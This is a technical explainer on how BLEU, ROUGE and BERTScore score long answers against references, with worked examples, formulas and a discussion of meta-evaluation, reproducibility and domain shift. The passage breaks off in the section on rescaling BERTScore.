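# Scoring Long Answers Against References with ROUGE, BLEU, BERTScore, BLEURT and BARTScore, and Why the Scores Degrade in New Domains

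## Scoring a long answer against a written reference

Reference-based evaluation grades machine-written text by comparing it with text written beforehand, usually by a person. In question answering, it requires a question, one or more answers written in advance (the references), and the answer being graded (the candidate). A formula or a trained model compares the candidate with the references and returns a score, which should be higher for better answers.

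Automatic metrics are attractive because they are cheaper and faster than human judgement. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired specialists to compare pairs of long answers. The specialists spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, and 260 judgements cost $845. An automatic metric scores the same answers in a moment, and a developer can rerun it after every change to a system.

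*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore et al., 2019) defines a metric as a function $f(x, \hat{x})$ that turns a reference $x$ and a candidate $\hat{x}$ into a real number. The function doesn't take the question as an input, so the reference has to capture whatever makes an answer good, which is difficult for one piece of text. The question of why bread goes stale illustrates the difficulty.

- Reference: "Bread goes stale because starch recrystallises as it ages."
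- Candidate A: "Bread goes stale because starch dissolves as it ages."
- Candidate B: "Loaves harden when their starch molecules realign into crystals."
- Candidate C: "Moisture moves from the soft crumb to the crust."

Candidate A is false because of a single word. Candidate B correctly paraphrases the reference. Candidate C is also correct, but it gives another cause, which the reference leaves out. Anyone who knows about bread would rank B and C above A. Real references run to a paragraph or more, but these are one sentence each to keep the arithmetic short.

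### What makes an answer long-form

Long-form question answering means answering a question with an explanation of several sentences or more. Researchers have not agreed on a much more precise definition. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, which presents 1.3 million human choices between pairs of answers, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) review six earlier descriptions of the task and find them inconsistent. They argue that length alone cannot define the task, because one question can have correct answers of very different lengths. The bread question, for example, can be answered in a sentence or a page.

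Their own definition is based on the question instead. The question must express one well-defined need for information, and answering it must take several detailed sentences that explain, reason or describe a process. This excludes requests for personal advice and questions that a single fact, a yes or no, or a piece of code would settle. Five students tested drafts of the definition on real prompts, and their agreement suggests that it is usable but unclear in borderline cases. They scored 0.65 on Gwet's AC1, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, in the first round and 0.55 in a second round with harder questions and revised wording.

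The field's central dataset is ELI5, which Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019) took from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". People there ask questions such as how jellyfish function without brains, and other users answer in plain language. Fan and colleagues kept a question if it had at least two more up-votes than down-votes and at least one of its answers did too. This left 272,000 questions, and the highest-voted answer to each became its reference.

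These references average 130 words, or 6.6 sentences. In the six other question-answering datasets that Fan and colleagues compared, answers average between 2 and 14 words. The questions differ too. About 45% are "why" questions and 27% are "how" questions, which a system can rarely answer by copying a phrase from a document.

An ELI5 reference is the reply that did best in a vote, rather than an answer an expert wrote to serve as a standard. Fan and colleagues read 500 of the pairs and judged that 94.5% of the references fully addressed the question. Many questions also had other answers that passed the voting rule.

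A later version of the dataset, hosted on Hugging Face, adds questions from a science forum and a history forum. Its data card, which *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) reproduces, equates a model's performance with its ROUGE score against the reference. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) still uses ELI5, taking 10,444 questions from it for training and 1,056 for testing.

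### Five metrics of four kinds

BLEU and ROUGE are lexical-overlap metrics, which count the words or runs of n consecutive words (n-grams) that the candidate shares with the reference. BERTScore is an embedding metric. It uses a language model to represent each word in its context as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares the embeddings of the two texts by a fixed rule. BLEURT (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) is a rating-trained metric, a model trained on human quality ratings to output a score. BARTScore (Yuan, Neubig and Liu, 2021) is a likelihood metric. It scores a text by the log probability that a language model assigns to it given another text, such as the reference.

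Other authors group the metrics differently. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, put BLEURT with BERTScore under "semantic similarity" and BARTScore with the LLM judges, which are large language models prompted to grade an answer. Jahan and colleagues describe BLEURT and BARTScore together as learned scoring models, although BLEURT depends on human ratings from particular kinds of text and BARTScore needs no ratings. This difference matters a lot when the subject changes. Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, separate metrics trained on ratings from metrics that apply a fixed procedure to a ready-made model. They place BERTScore in the second group, along with Prism, a likelihood metric for translation.

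None of the five metrics was originally developed for long answers. BLEU (2002) was developed to score translations, and ROUGE (2004) to score summaries. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems. Sellam and colleagues trained BLEURT on ratings of translated news to compare single sentences, and also tested it on data-to-text generation, in which a system turns structured records into prose. Yuan and colleagues tested BARTScore on summarisation, translation and data-to-text generation.

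In all of these tasks, the input determines most of the output's content. Two good translations of a sentence differ mainly in wording, and two good summaries at least draw on the same document. A question constrains its answer much less, as Candidates B and C show. When Fan and colleagues adopted ROUGE for ELI5, they named the diversity of possible answers as a difficulty, but they kept the metric because its average over a whole test set still helped them rank related models. Four years later, Xu and colleagues found that ROUGE was the only reference-based metric used in earlier work on long answers, and that nobody had validated such metrics for this purpose. They tested the metrics themselves and found that the scores agreed poorly with human preferences.

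### Measuring agreement with people

Checking how well a metric agrees with human judgements is called meta-evaluation. There are several ways to measure this agreement, and they can give quite different impressions of the same metric. Suppose two systems each write two answers to one question. A person rates all four out of ten, and a metric scores them.

| Answer | Written by | Human rating | Metric score |
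|---|---|---|---|
| P | System 1 | 8 | 0.30 |
| Q | System 1 | 6 | 0.40 |
| R | System 2 | 4 | 0.10 |
| S | System 2 | 2 | 0.20 |

Pearson correlation measures how close the two columns come to a straight-line relation. With $h$ for the human ratings, $m$ for the metric scores and a bar for an average,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)(m_i - \bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2 \, \sum_i (m_i - \bar m)^2}}$$

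The result ranges from −1 to 1, and here it is 0.60. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of raw values, so only the order counts. It is also 0.60 here because the numbers in both columns are evenly spaced.

Kendall correlation compares answers in pairs. Four answers make six pairs, and the metric and the person agree on which answer is better in four of them and disagree in two, P against Q and R against S. Kendall correlation is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which gives (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the metric gives the higher score to the answer the person preferred, which is 4/6, or 0.67. Without ties, the two carry the same information, since Kendall correlation is twice the accuracy minus one. A Kendall correlation of 0.33 in one paper and a pairwise accuracy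 of 0.67 in another may therefore describe equally good metrics. Random guessing averages 0 on Kendall correlation and 0.5 on pairwise accuracy.

If the metric's score for Q rises from 0.40 to 0.90, the order of the answers stays the same, so Spearman, Kendall and pairwise accuracy do not change, but Pearson falls from 0.60 to about 0.40. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) lists this sensitivity to outliers as a known limitation of Pearson correlation.

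Comparing metric scores with human ratings requires a rule for ties. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) follows the common practice of leaving out pairs that people rated equal, and describes tied metric scores on individual texts as a problem without a reliable fix. *Ties Matter* (2023) treats the metric as a classifier with three possible outputs for each pair (first answer better, second answer better, or tie), so a metric gets credit for a tie when people also rated the pair equal.

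Pairwise accuracy is often the natural choice for long answers because people often judge them by choosing between two. Each example in the data that Xu and colleagues compiled has a question, two answers and a human choice between them, but no rating to correlate with a metric's scores.

The figures so far describe answer-level agreement, which the translation literature calls segment-level. System-level agreement comes from averaging each system's scores before comparing them. System 1 averages 7 from the person and 0.35 from the metric, while System 2 averages 3 and 0.15. The metric ranks the systems correctly even though it got the order of the answers wrong within each system, because averaging hid those errors. Good system-level agreement therefore doesn't mean that the score of a single answer can be trusted.

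With many questions the order of operations is what separates the two levels. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) writes them side by side, for $n$ questions, a table $X$ of human scores, a table $Y$ of metric scores, and any correlation $C$:

$$r_{\text{answer}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C(X_i, Y_i) \qquad\qquad r_{\text{system}} = C(\bar X, \bar Y)$$

The expression on the left computes a correlation for each question $i$, where $X_i$ and $Y_i$ hold the scores of all the systems' answers to that question, and then averages the correlations. The expression on the right averages each system's scores over all questions and then computes a single correlation. Some researchers instead pool the answers to every question and compute one answer-level correlation. This pooled correlation depends both on how well the metric separates good answers from bad ones and on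 how well it separates easy questions from hard ones, so it is not interchangeable with a per-question correlation.

System-level correlations are also unreliable when there are few systems to compare. With two systems, as in the table of four answers, the correlation can only be 1 or −1 unless there is a tie, so a perfect correlation means very little. Real comparisons involve more systems, though usually not many, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that this makes rankings of metrics unstable.

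Different kinds of evidence supported the five metrics when they were introduced. Oliva and colleagues tabulate the original validation of four of them, and the BLEURT row is based on Sellam and colleagues.

| Metric | Kind | First validated on | Correlation used | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Lexical-overlap | Translation | Pearson | System |
| ROUGE | Lexical-overlap | Summarisation | Pearson, Spearman, Kendall | System |
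| BERTScore | Embedding | Translation, image captions | Pearson, Kendall | System and single text |
| BLEURT | Rating-trained | Translation, data-to-text | Pearson, Kendall | Single text |
| BARTScore | Likelihood | Summarisation, translation, data-to-text | Spearman, Kendall | System and single text |

This evidence only weakly supports using ROUGE to grade an individual long answer, because the original validation involved a different task and evaluated whole systems.

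### Domain shift

Domain shift means using a metric on subject matter, styles or error types unlike those used to train or validate it. For example, the training data for a metric based on human ratings of translated news may include few sentences about starch, so the metric's scores may not reflect that "dissolves" and "recrystallises" are close to opposites in that context.

A metric that copes with a new domain's vocabulary can still face an unfamiliar mix of errors, which is easier to overlook. Zouhar and colleagues compared biomedical translations with the usual test material of WMT, the annual machine translation competition whose ratings train most such metrics. Fluency problems made up 66% of the errors in the biomedical set and 47% in the WMT set, while accuracy errors made up 18% and 44%. A similar problem can arise without a change of subject. Sellam and colleagues describe quality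 drift, in which systems improve over time, so a metric trained on ratings from 2015 may fail to tell the best systems of 2019 apart.

Jahan and colleagues say that reference-based metrics do poorly under "domain adaptation", by which they evidently mean domain shift, because the metrics rely on fixed human-written references and on general-domain semantics. They give both reasons in one sentence of their introduction, without a citation. The second reason can apply only to BERTScore, BLEURT and BARTScore, which use a language model, because BLEU and ROUGE only match strings. The first applies to all five metrics, but references are just as fixed in a familiar domain as in a new one, so it explains a drop in performance only if references in the new domain are worse or good answers there differ more from them.

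## Counting shared words with BLEU and ROUGE

BLEU and ROUGE need no language model or training data. Both are calculated by counting matches and dividing by lengths, so anyone can check a score by hand. They remain widely used. Of the 113 studies reviewed in *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* (2025), 74 used ROUGE, 60 used BLEU, and 20 used embedding methods such as BERTScore. ROUGE was still among the headline metrics of a scientific question answering competition in 2026, according to *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), an entrant's account.

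### BLEU: precision with a penalty for short answers

*BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) is based on the idea that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. The simplest measure of closeness is precision, the share of the candidate's words that also occur in a reference. Repeating a common word can inflate it. The candidate "the the the the the the the" has a precision of 7/7 against "The cat is on the mat", because "the" occurs in the reference.

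BLEU therefore clips the counts. A word earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference, which brings the score down to 2/7. The same rule applies to longer n-grams. For a test set of many candidates, BLEU adds up the counts before dividing:

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{C} \sum_{g \in C} \min\big(\text{Count}_C(g),\ \text{MaxRef}_C(g)\big)}{\sum_{C} \sum_{g \in C} \text{Count}_C(g)}$$

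Here $C$ runs over the candidates and $g$ over the distinct n-grams in each candidate. $\text{Count}_C(g)$ is the number of times $g$ occurs in the candidate, and $\text{MaxRef}_C(g)$ is the largest number of times it occurs in any one of that candidate's references.

Single words mostly show whether the candidate has the right content, and longer n-grams show whether it reads fluently. BLEU combines the precisions for $n = 1$ to $4$ with a geometric mean because precision falls roughly exponentially as $n$ grows, so single-word precision would dominate an arithmetic mean.

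Precision alone favours very short candidates. The two words "of the" get perfect precision against any reference that contains the phrase. The usual remedy is to measure recall as well, the share of the reference that the candidate covers, but Papineni and colleagues wanted to allow several references with different wordings. If three translators wrote "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", the candidate "I always invariably perpetually do" covers more of their words than "I always do", and it is a worse translation. They chose a brevity penalty instead:

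$$BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \log p_n\right)$$

The total length of the candidates is $c$, and $r$ is the total length of the references, counting for each candidate only the reference closest to it in length. The standard settings are $N = 4$ and equal weights $w_n = 1/4$. The score lies between 0 and 1, though many papers multiply it by 100 and report it in points.

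Candidate A, the false answer about bread, and the reference each have nine words, not counting the full stop. Eight of Candidate A's words match the reference. The exception is "dissolves", which appears in two of the eight two-word sequences, three of the seven three-word sequences and four of the six four-word sequences, so those don't match either. The precisions are therefore 8/9, 6/8, 4/7 and 2/6, and their geometric mean is 0.60. The brevity penalty is 1 because the lengths are equal, so Candidate A's BLEU score is also 0.60.

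Candidate B, the correct paraphrase, shares only the word "starch" with the reference. Its single-word precision is 1/9, and its two-, three- and four-word precisions are 0. BLEU uses the geometric mean of these four precisions, which is 0 if any of them is 0, so Candidate B's BLEU score is 0. Candidate C shares no words with the reference and also gets 0.

Papineni and colleagues knew that a zero precision was harsh, but they expected it to be extremely rare in a test set of reasonable size, where the counts from hundreds of sentences are added together. They required BLEU to match human judgement only on average over a test set, so they compared five whole systems (three commercial translation programs and two human translators). BLEU's scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the ratings of ten native English speakers. The programs scored between 0.05 and 0.09 and the humans 0.19 and 0.26,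 and such a wide gap between two groups makes a high correlation easier to reach. But BLEU also put the programs in the right order, including two that were close together.

### ROUGE: how much of the reference the candidate covers

Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, adapted the idea to summaries and turned it around. ROUGE-N measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the candidate. For a reference $X$ and a candidate $Y$,

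$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\sum_{g \in X} \min\big(\text{Count}_X(g),\ \text{Count}_Y(g)\big)}{\sum_{g \in X} \text{Count}_X(g)}$$

where $g$ runs over the different n-grams of length $N$ in the reference, and the two counts are the number of times $g$ occurs in each text. ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses pairs of neighbouring words.

ROUGE-L doesn't need a fixed n-gram length. It finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference has $m$ words, the candidate has $n$ words and the longest common subsequence has $LCS(X, Y)$ words, then

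$$R = \frac{LCS(X,Y)}{m} \qquad P = \frac{LCS(X,Y)}{n} \qquad F = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R + \beta^2 P}$$

$R$ is recall, $P$ is precision, and $F$ combines them, with $\beta$ setting the weight of recall. When $\beta = 1$, the two have equal weight. In the DUC summarisation competitions, whose data Lin used, $\beta$ was so large that only recall counted. Current software often reports recall, precision and $F$ for ROUGE-N as well, dividing the same count of matches by the candidate's length to get precision.

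In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". With $\beta = 1$, ROUGE-L gives "police kill the gunman" a score of 0.75 and "the gunman kill police" 0.50. ROUGE-2 gives them equal scores because each shares only the pair "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L distinguishes them because it takes account of word order across the whole sentence, although 0.50 is still high for a sentence that reverses who killed whom. Lin also proposed ROUGE-S, which counts shared pairs of words that appear in the same order, with any gap between them. It gives the two sentences 0.50 and 0.17.

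For the bread answers, recall, precision and F-score are all equal, because the reference and the three candidates have nine words each.

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (false) | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| B (correct paraphrase) | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| C (correct, another cause) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Why the false answer wins

Both metrics give every word the same weight. Candidate A loses one ninth of its ROUGE-1 score for replacing "recrystallises", the key word in the explanation, and would lose as much for replacing "it". Some evaluators delete very common words before counting, but that helps little here. Without "because", "as" and "it", Candidate A still matches five of the remaining six words.

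Neither metric counts a synonym as a match. Candidate B gets no credit for using "loaves" for "bread", "harden" for "goes stale" or "realign into crystals" for "recrystallises". Its only match is "starch", the one content word with no convenient substitute. Systematic tests with paraphrases show the same weakness on a larger scale.

Papineni and colleagues acknowledged this objection, noting that BLEU penalises "East Asian economy" heavily if every reference has "economy of East Asia". They argued that the effect cancels out when the metric treats all systems alike and the references come from translators with different styles. That is reasonable for translation. For long answers, the effect cancels out only if every system departs from the reference's wording to about the same degree, but systems differ in style. On ELI5, where the references are Reddit comments, a system that writes like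 a Reddit commenter has an advantage over one that writes like an encyclopaedia, regardless of which explains better.

### How length changes the score

Adding text to an answer can't reduce its ROUGE-N recall, because the existing matches remain, but each added word that doesn't match lowers its precision. BLEU's brevity penalty lowers the scores of short answers. Two more answers to the bread question show these effects. One is a fragment, "Bread goes stale because starch". The other repeats the reference word for word and adds Candidate C as a second sentence, so it is correct and gives two causes instead of one.

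| Answer | Words | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 precision | ROUGE-1 F-score | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A (false) | 9 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Fragment | 5 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Reference plus Candidate C | 18 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

The fullest correct answer scores lower than the false one on both F-score and BLEU. Its F-score is even lower than that of the fragment, which explains nothing. It has the highest recall, but it would still have the highest recall if its second sentence were nonsense. Whether long or short answers look better therefore depends partly on whether a paper reports recall or F-score, and "ROUGE-1" can refer to either.

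Answers from real systems show a similar pattern. In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) sorted answers from seven language models on three datasets into five equal groups by length. ROUGE-L fell as the answers got longer, which they attribute to extra material lowering precision. The formula predicts a fall, but sorting by length doesn't hold answer quality constant, so some of the fall could have other causes.

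The mismatch is most severe when the reference is much shorter than the answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which re-examines methods for detecting false statements by language models, gives the example of a reference consisting only of "1813", the year *Pride and Prejudice* came out. A model's correct twelve-word answer has a recall of 1, a precision of 1/12 and an F-score of 0.15, well below the 0.3 threshold the paper uses to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. No answer of six words or more can reach 0.3 against a one-word reference. Responses of over 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) consistently fell below the threshold, and penalties for length were the most frequent kind of ROUGE error. Much longer answers can reach 0.3 against a paragraph-long reference, so the threshold and the 100-token figure shouldn't be applied to ELI5.

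Length also affects the score through common words. Any two English paragraphs share words like "the", "of", "is" and "and", and longer paragraphs share more of them. These matches give an answer a minimum score even if it has nothing to do with the question. Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) measured such a minimum in *RECOM*, using 11,528 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit. Five language models answered each question, and the researchers scored each answer against the replies that people had posted. They then paired every question with an answer to a different question and scored again. In their results, BLEU-1 is BLEU with single words only, and all scores are out of 100.

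| Metric | Answers to the right question | Answers to another question |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 21.1 to 22.6 | 16.6 |
| ROUGE-1 | 22.2 to 25.1 | 15.2 |
| ROUGE-L | 16.7 to 21.8 | 12.3 |
| ROUGE-2 | 5.4 to 7.2 | 1.5 |

An answer about something else earned about three quarters of the BLEU-1 score and nearly two thirds of the ROUGE-1 score. For ROUGE-2 the share was about a quarter, since unrelated texts have fewer word pairs in common. These shares depend on the setup. The answers were short, averaging 12 to 33 words depending on the model, which should lower the scores of unrelated answers. But each answer received its best score over all the replies to a question, typically 14, which raises those scores because a random answer has many chances to match. On ELI5, where the texts are much longer, copied and random answers score well too.

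Of the five models, the two whose answers averaged 12 and 15 words had the highest ROUGE-L scores, 21.1 and 21.8, while the three averaging 27 to 33 words scored between 16.7 and 18.1. The length penalty alone probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the floor for ROUGE-L varied by only about one point between models.

A ROUGE-1 score of 0.25 is hard to interpret without knowing what an unrelated answer of similar length would score on the same questions. Krishnappa and colleagues recommend reporting that baseline next to the score. Computing it only requires running the metric again with the answers shuffled.

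### Settings that change the number

BLEU and ROUGE are each a family of calculations, and a score reported as "ROUGE-L" depends on several choices that the name doesn't specify. Small examples show how much these choices can affect the score.

| Setting | Example | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Tokeniser | BLEU of Candidate A, ignoring the full stop or counting it as a word | 0.60 or 0.66 |
| Smoothing | BLEU of Candidate B with none, with 0.1 added to each zero count, or with the zero counts replaced by 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 | 0, 0.02 or 0.05 |
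| Stemming | ROUGE-L of "police kill the gunman", off or on | 0.75 or 1 |
| Unit for ROUGE-L | Two sentences in reversed order, compared as one text or by sentence | 0.50 or 1 |
| Several references | ROUGE scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 against three references, taking the best, Lin's procedure or the mean | 0.60, 0.53 or 0.40 |

The tokeniser, the program that splits text into words, determines whether punctuation counts, whether "soft-crumbed" is one word or two, and often whether capital letters matter. If the full stop counts as a word, Candidate C shares it with the reference, and its ROUGE-1 score rises from 0 to 0.10. Stemming reduces words to their stems, so that "killed" matches "kill". It does not help Candidate B, because "crystals" and "recrystallises" begin differently and so have different stems.

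Smoothing replaces zero counts with small positive numbers so that having no matches at one n-gram length doesn't make the whole BLEU score zero. It hardly matters over a large test set, but scoring each answer separately, as Krishnappa and colleagues did, requires it. Scores for answers that share no long phrases with the reference then depend mostly on the smoothing rule.

ROUGE-L depends on word order, so the score can change depending on whether texts are compared whole or sentence by sentence. Suppose the reference is "Starch recrystallises. Moisture escapes." and the candidate has the same two sentences in the opposite order. Compared as one text, their longest common subsequence is two words out of four. Lin's version for whole summaries compares each reference sentence with every candidate sentence and takes the union of the matched words, which gives four out of four. TorchMetrics'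 *ROUGE Score*, the documentation of one software package, lists the two versions as separate outputs, "rougeL" and "rougeLsum". An answer of several paragraphs can often put its points in more than one sensible order, so comparing it as one text penalises some harmless differences.

With several references, Lin's ROUGE takes the best score. In practice, his package leaves out each reference in turn, takes the best score among the rest and averages the results. This puts human and machine summaries on equal terms, since a human summary has to be compared with one reference fewer. BLEU handles several references through its clipping rule, and more references give more chances to match. In the study by Papineni and colleagues, the same translations by the better human translator scored 0.26 against two references and 0.35 against four. *References Matter* (2025) found that the choice of references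 can also change how summarisation systems rank by ROUGE.

Researchers don't agree on the best n-gram length for ROUGE either. Oliva and colleagues collect studies that compared the variants with human judgement and reached different conclusions. ROUGE-1 did worst and ROUGE-4 best on one set of news summaries, ROUGE-3 correlated better on scientific articles, and ROUGE-1 did best on another dataset. Someone who tries several variants and reports the one that favours their system could find a precedent for most choices.

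### Scores that other researchers cannot reproduce

In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) points out that undisclosed settings can change scores by more than many of the improvements that papers announce. Post took one system's output in twelve translation directions and computed BLEU with several common ways of preparing the text. Scores for the same translations differed by about one point on average. For German to English they ranged from 31.2 to 33.0, and ignoring capital letters raised the highest of them to 34.2.

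Preparing the reference is the main danger, because it changes what the candidate has to match. In one test, Post replaced every rare word in both the output and the references with a placeholder. BLEU for English to Finnish rose from 22.2 to 25.4, because two placeholders match even when they replace different words. Post also tried to work out which settings seven well-known translation papers had used. The settings remained unclear for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind current language models.

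Post's remedy was SacreBLEU, a program that applies its own tokeniser to untouched text and prints a line recording the settings and software version, but it solved the problem only for people who used it properly. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021) examined 769 papers and found researchers copying BLEU scores from earlier publications to compare with their own, a practice that was rare before 2015. Many researchers also left out SacreBLEU's line of settings. The paper showed the risk of such comparisons on recent systems, where normalising punctuation and splitting words aggressively raised BLEU by several points.

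The problem is worse for ROUGE, because some packages also compute it incorrectly. Grusky (2023), in *Rogue Scores*, reviewed more than two thousand publications that used ROUGE and found that they routinely omitted the settings needed to reproduce their scores. Many used nonstandard packages with these errors. Since papers rarely cite the package they used, readers usually can't tell which scores are wrong. Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, surveyed how researchers use metrics for generated text and also found missing implementation details.

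Comparing one's own ROUGE-L score on long answers with a competitor's published score is common but unreliable, because a gap of one or two points could come entirely from different tokenisers or from the choice between "rougeL" and "rougeLsum". It is safer to obtain the competitor's answers and score both sets with the same package, settings and references.

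## Comparing word embeddings with BERTScore

Candidate B, the correct paraphrase, scored very low on BLEU and ROUGE because it shares only one word with the reference. Zhang and colleagues designed BERTScore to recognise paraphrases. It still uses precision and recall, but different words can also match partially, depending on how similar their embeddings are. In one of their examples, the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad", which shares two words with the reference, higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", which shares one. BERTScore can match "imported" with "foreign" and "consumers" with "people".

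### From words to a score

BERTScore needs an encoder, a language model such as BERT that turns text into embeddings. BERT first splits the text into tokens, and a rare word like "recrystallises" usually becomes several of them. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts every token's embedding based on the other tokens. The word "starch" therefore has a different embedding in a sentence about bread than in one about laundry.

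The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. If $u_i$ is the embedding of the reference's $i$-th token and $v_j$ that of the candidate's $j$-th token, their similarity is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{u_i \cdot v_j}{\lVert u_i \rVert \, \lVert v_j \rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the embeddings' lengths. The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. BERTScore scales every embedding to length 1 beforehand, which leaves only the numerator to calculate.

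Each token is then paired with the most similar token in the other text, a procedure known as greedy matching. Recall averages these best similarities over the reference's tokens, and precision averages them over the candidate's:

$$R = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j} s_{ij} \qquad P = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{i} s_{ij} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of tokens in the reference and the candidate. If there are several references, BERTScore takes the best score.

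BERTScore can match several tokens to the same token in the other text, so it has no equivalent of BLEU's clipping. Zhang and colleagues also tried a matching method that limits how much each token can be used. It did not consistently agree better with human ratings, so they kept the simpler method.

### A contradiction that scores like a paraphrase

A shortened version of the bread example shows how the calculation works. The reference is "starch recrystallises". The candidate "starch dissolves" is false, and the candidate "starch realigns" is a fair paraphrase. The similarities in this table are invented, and each word counts as one token.

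| Reference token | "starch" in "starch dissolves" | "dissolves" | "starch" in "starch realigns" | "realigns" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| starch | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| recrystallises | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

For "starch dissolves", the best matches are 0.96 and 0.88 in both directions, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.92. For "starch realigns", they are 0.96 and 0.90, which gives 0.93. The false statement, "starch dissolves", therefore scores only 0.01 less than the paraphrase, "starch realigns". The candidate "starch" alone, with the same embedding as in "starch dissolves", would have a precision of 0.96, a recall of 0.87 and an F1 of 0.91, even though it makes no claim.

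The numbers in this example are invented, but there is good reason to expect real scores to behave the same way. Encoders like BERT learn by predicting hidden words from the words around them. Both "dissolves" and "recrystallises" fit after "starch", so training gives them similar embeddings. Opposites tend to appear in the same contexts. Saadany and Orăsan (2021), in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, call this the antonymy problem and give a real example from restaurant reviews. Changing "the best" pizza to "the worst" gave a BERTScore of 0.86, while a harmless change from "crusted" to "layer" gave 0.90.

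Zhang and colleagues found similar errors. They ranked 560 German-to-English translations by human rating and by BERTScore. One translation mistakenly said that a lack of English, instead of German, kept people out of the job market. It ranked 558th by human rating and 131st by BERTScore. Another replaced Monday with Tuesday and ranked 413th by human rating and 135th by BERTScore.

### Giving rare words more weight

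Plain BERTScore gives every token the same weight, so "it" counts as much as "recrystallises". An optional setting weights tokens by inverse document frequency (idf), which is higher for tokens that occur in fewer references. With $M$ references, the weight of a token $w$ is

$$\text{idf}(w) = -\log\left(\frac{\text{number of references containing } w}{M}\right)$$

and recall becomes a weighted average, in which $\text{idf}_i$ is the weight of the reference's $i$-th token:

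$$R_{\text{idf}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{idf}_i \, \max_{j} s_{ij}}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{idf}_i}$$

Precision works the same way with the candidate's tokens. The software also adds one to the counts so that tokens missing from the references don't cause an error.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 references contain "starch" and one contains "recrystallises". "Starch" then gets a weight of 3.0 and "recrystallises" gets 6.9. With these weights, recall is 0.904 for "starch dissolves" and 0.918 for "starch realigns", so the gap grows from 0.010 to 0.014. Weighting helps here because the important word is rare. It can also do harm, because a common word like "not" gets a low weight even though it can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

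The weights also depend on the test set. In a set where every question is about starch, the word "starch" would have a weight near zero. The same answer and reference can therefore get a different score when the other references change, which complicates comparisons between domains.

### Why scores fall in a narrow band

BERTScore can in theory range from −1 to 1. With RoBERTa-large, the encoder Zhang and colleagues used for English, scores often lie between 0.85 and 0.95, according to the developers' note *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*.

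The geometry of the embeddings is a likely cause. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the cosine similarity of randomly chosen words in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. If the embeddings were spread evenly in all directions, the average similarity would be 0. It was higher in almost every layer, which means the embeddings occupy a narrow cone. The average was about 0.6 in the middle layers of GPT-2 and close to 1 in its last layer. The study did not include RoBERTa, and Zhang and colleagues describe the geometry only as a potential explanation.

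Greedy matching raises scores further because it keeps only the best match for each token. In the invented table, the four similarities for "starch dissolves" average 0.85, but the score is 0.92. Each token has more possible matches in a longer text, so unrelated paragraphs should score higher than unrelated sentences.

Zhang and colleagues offer baseline rescaling to make the scores easier to read. They pair sentences at random from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, and average BERTScore over at least half a million pairs. This gives a baseline $b$, roughly the score of two unrelated sentences. A raw score $X$ then becomes

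$$\hat{X} = \frac{X - b}{1 - b}$$

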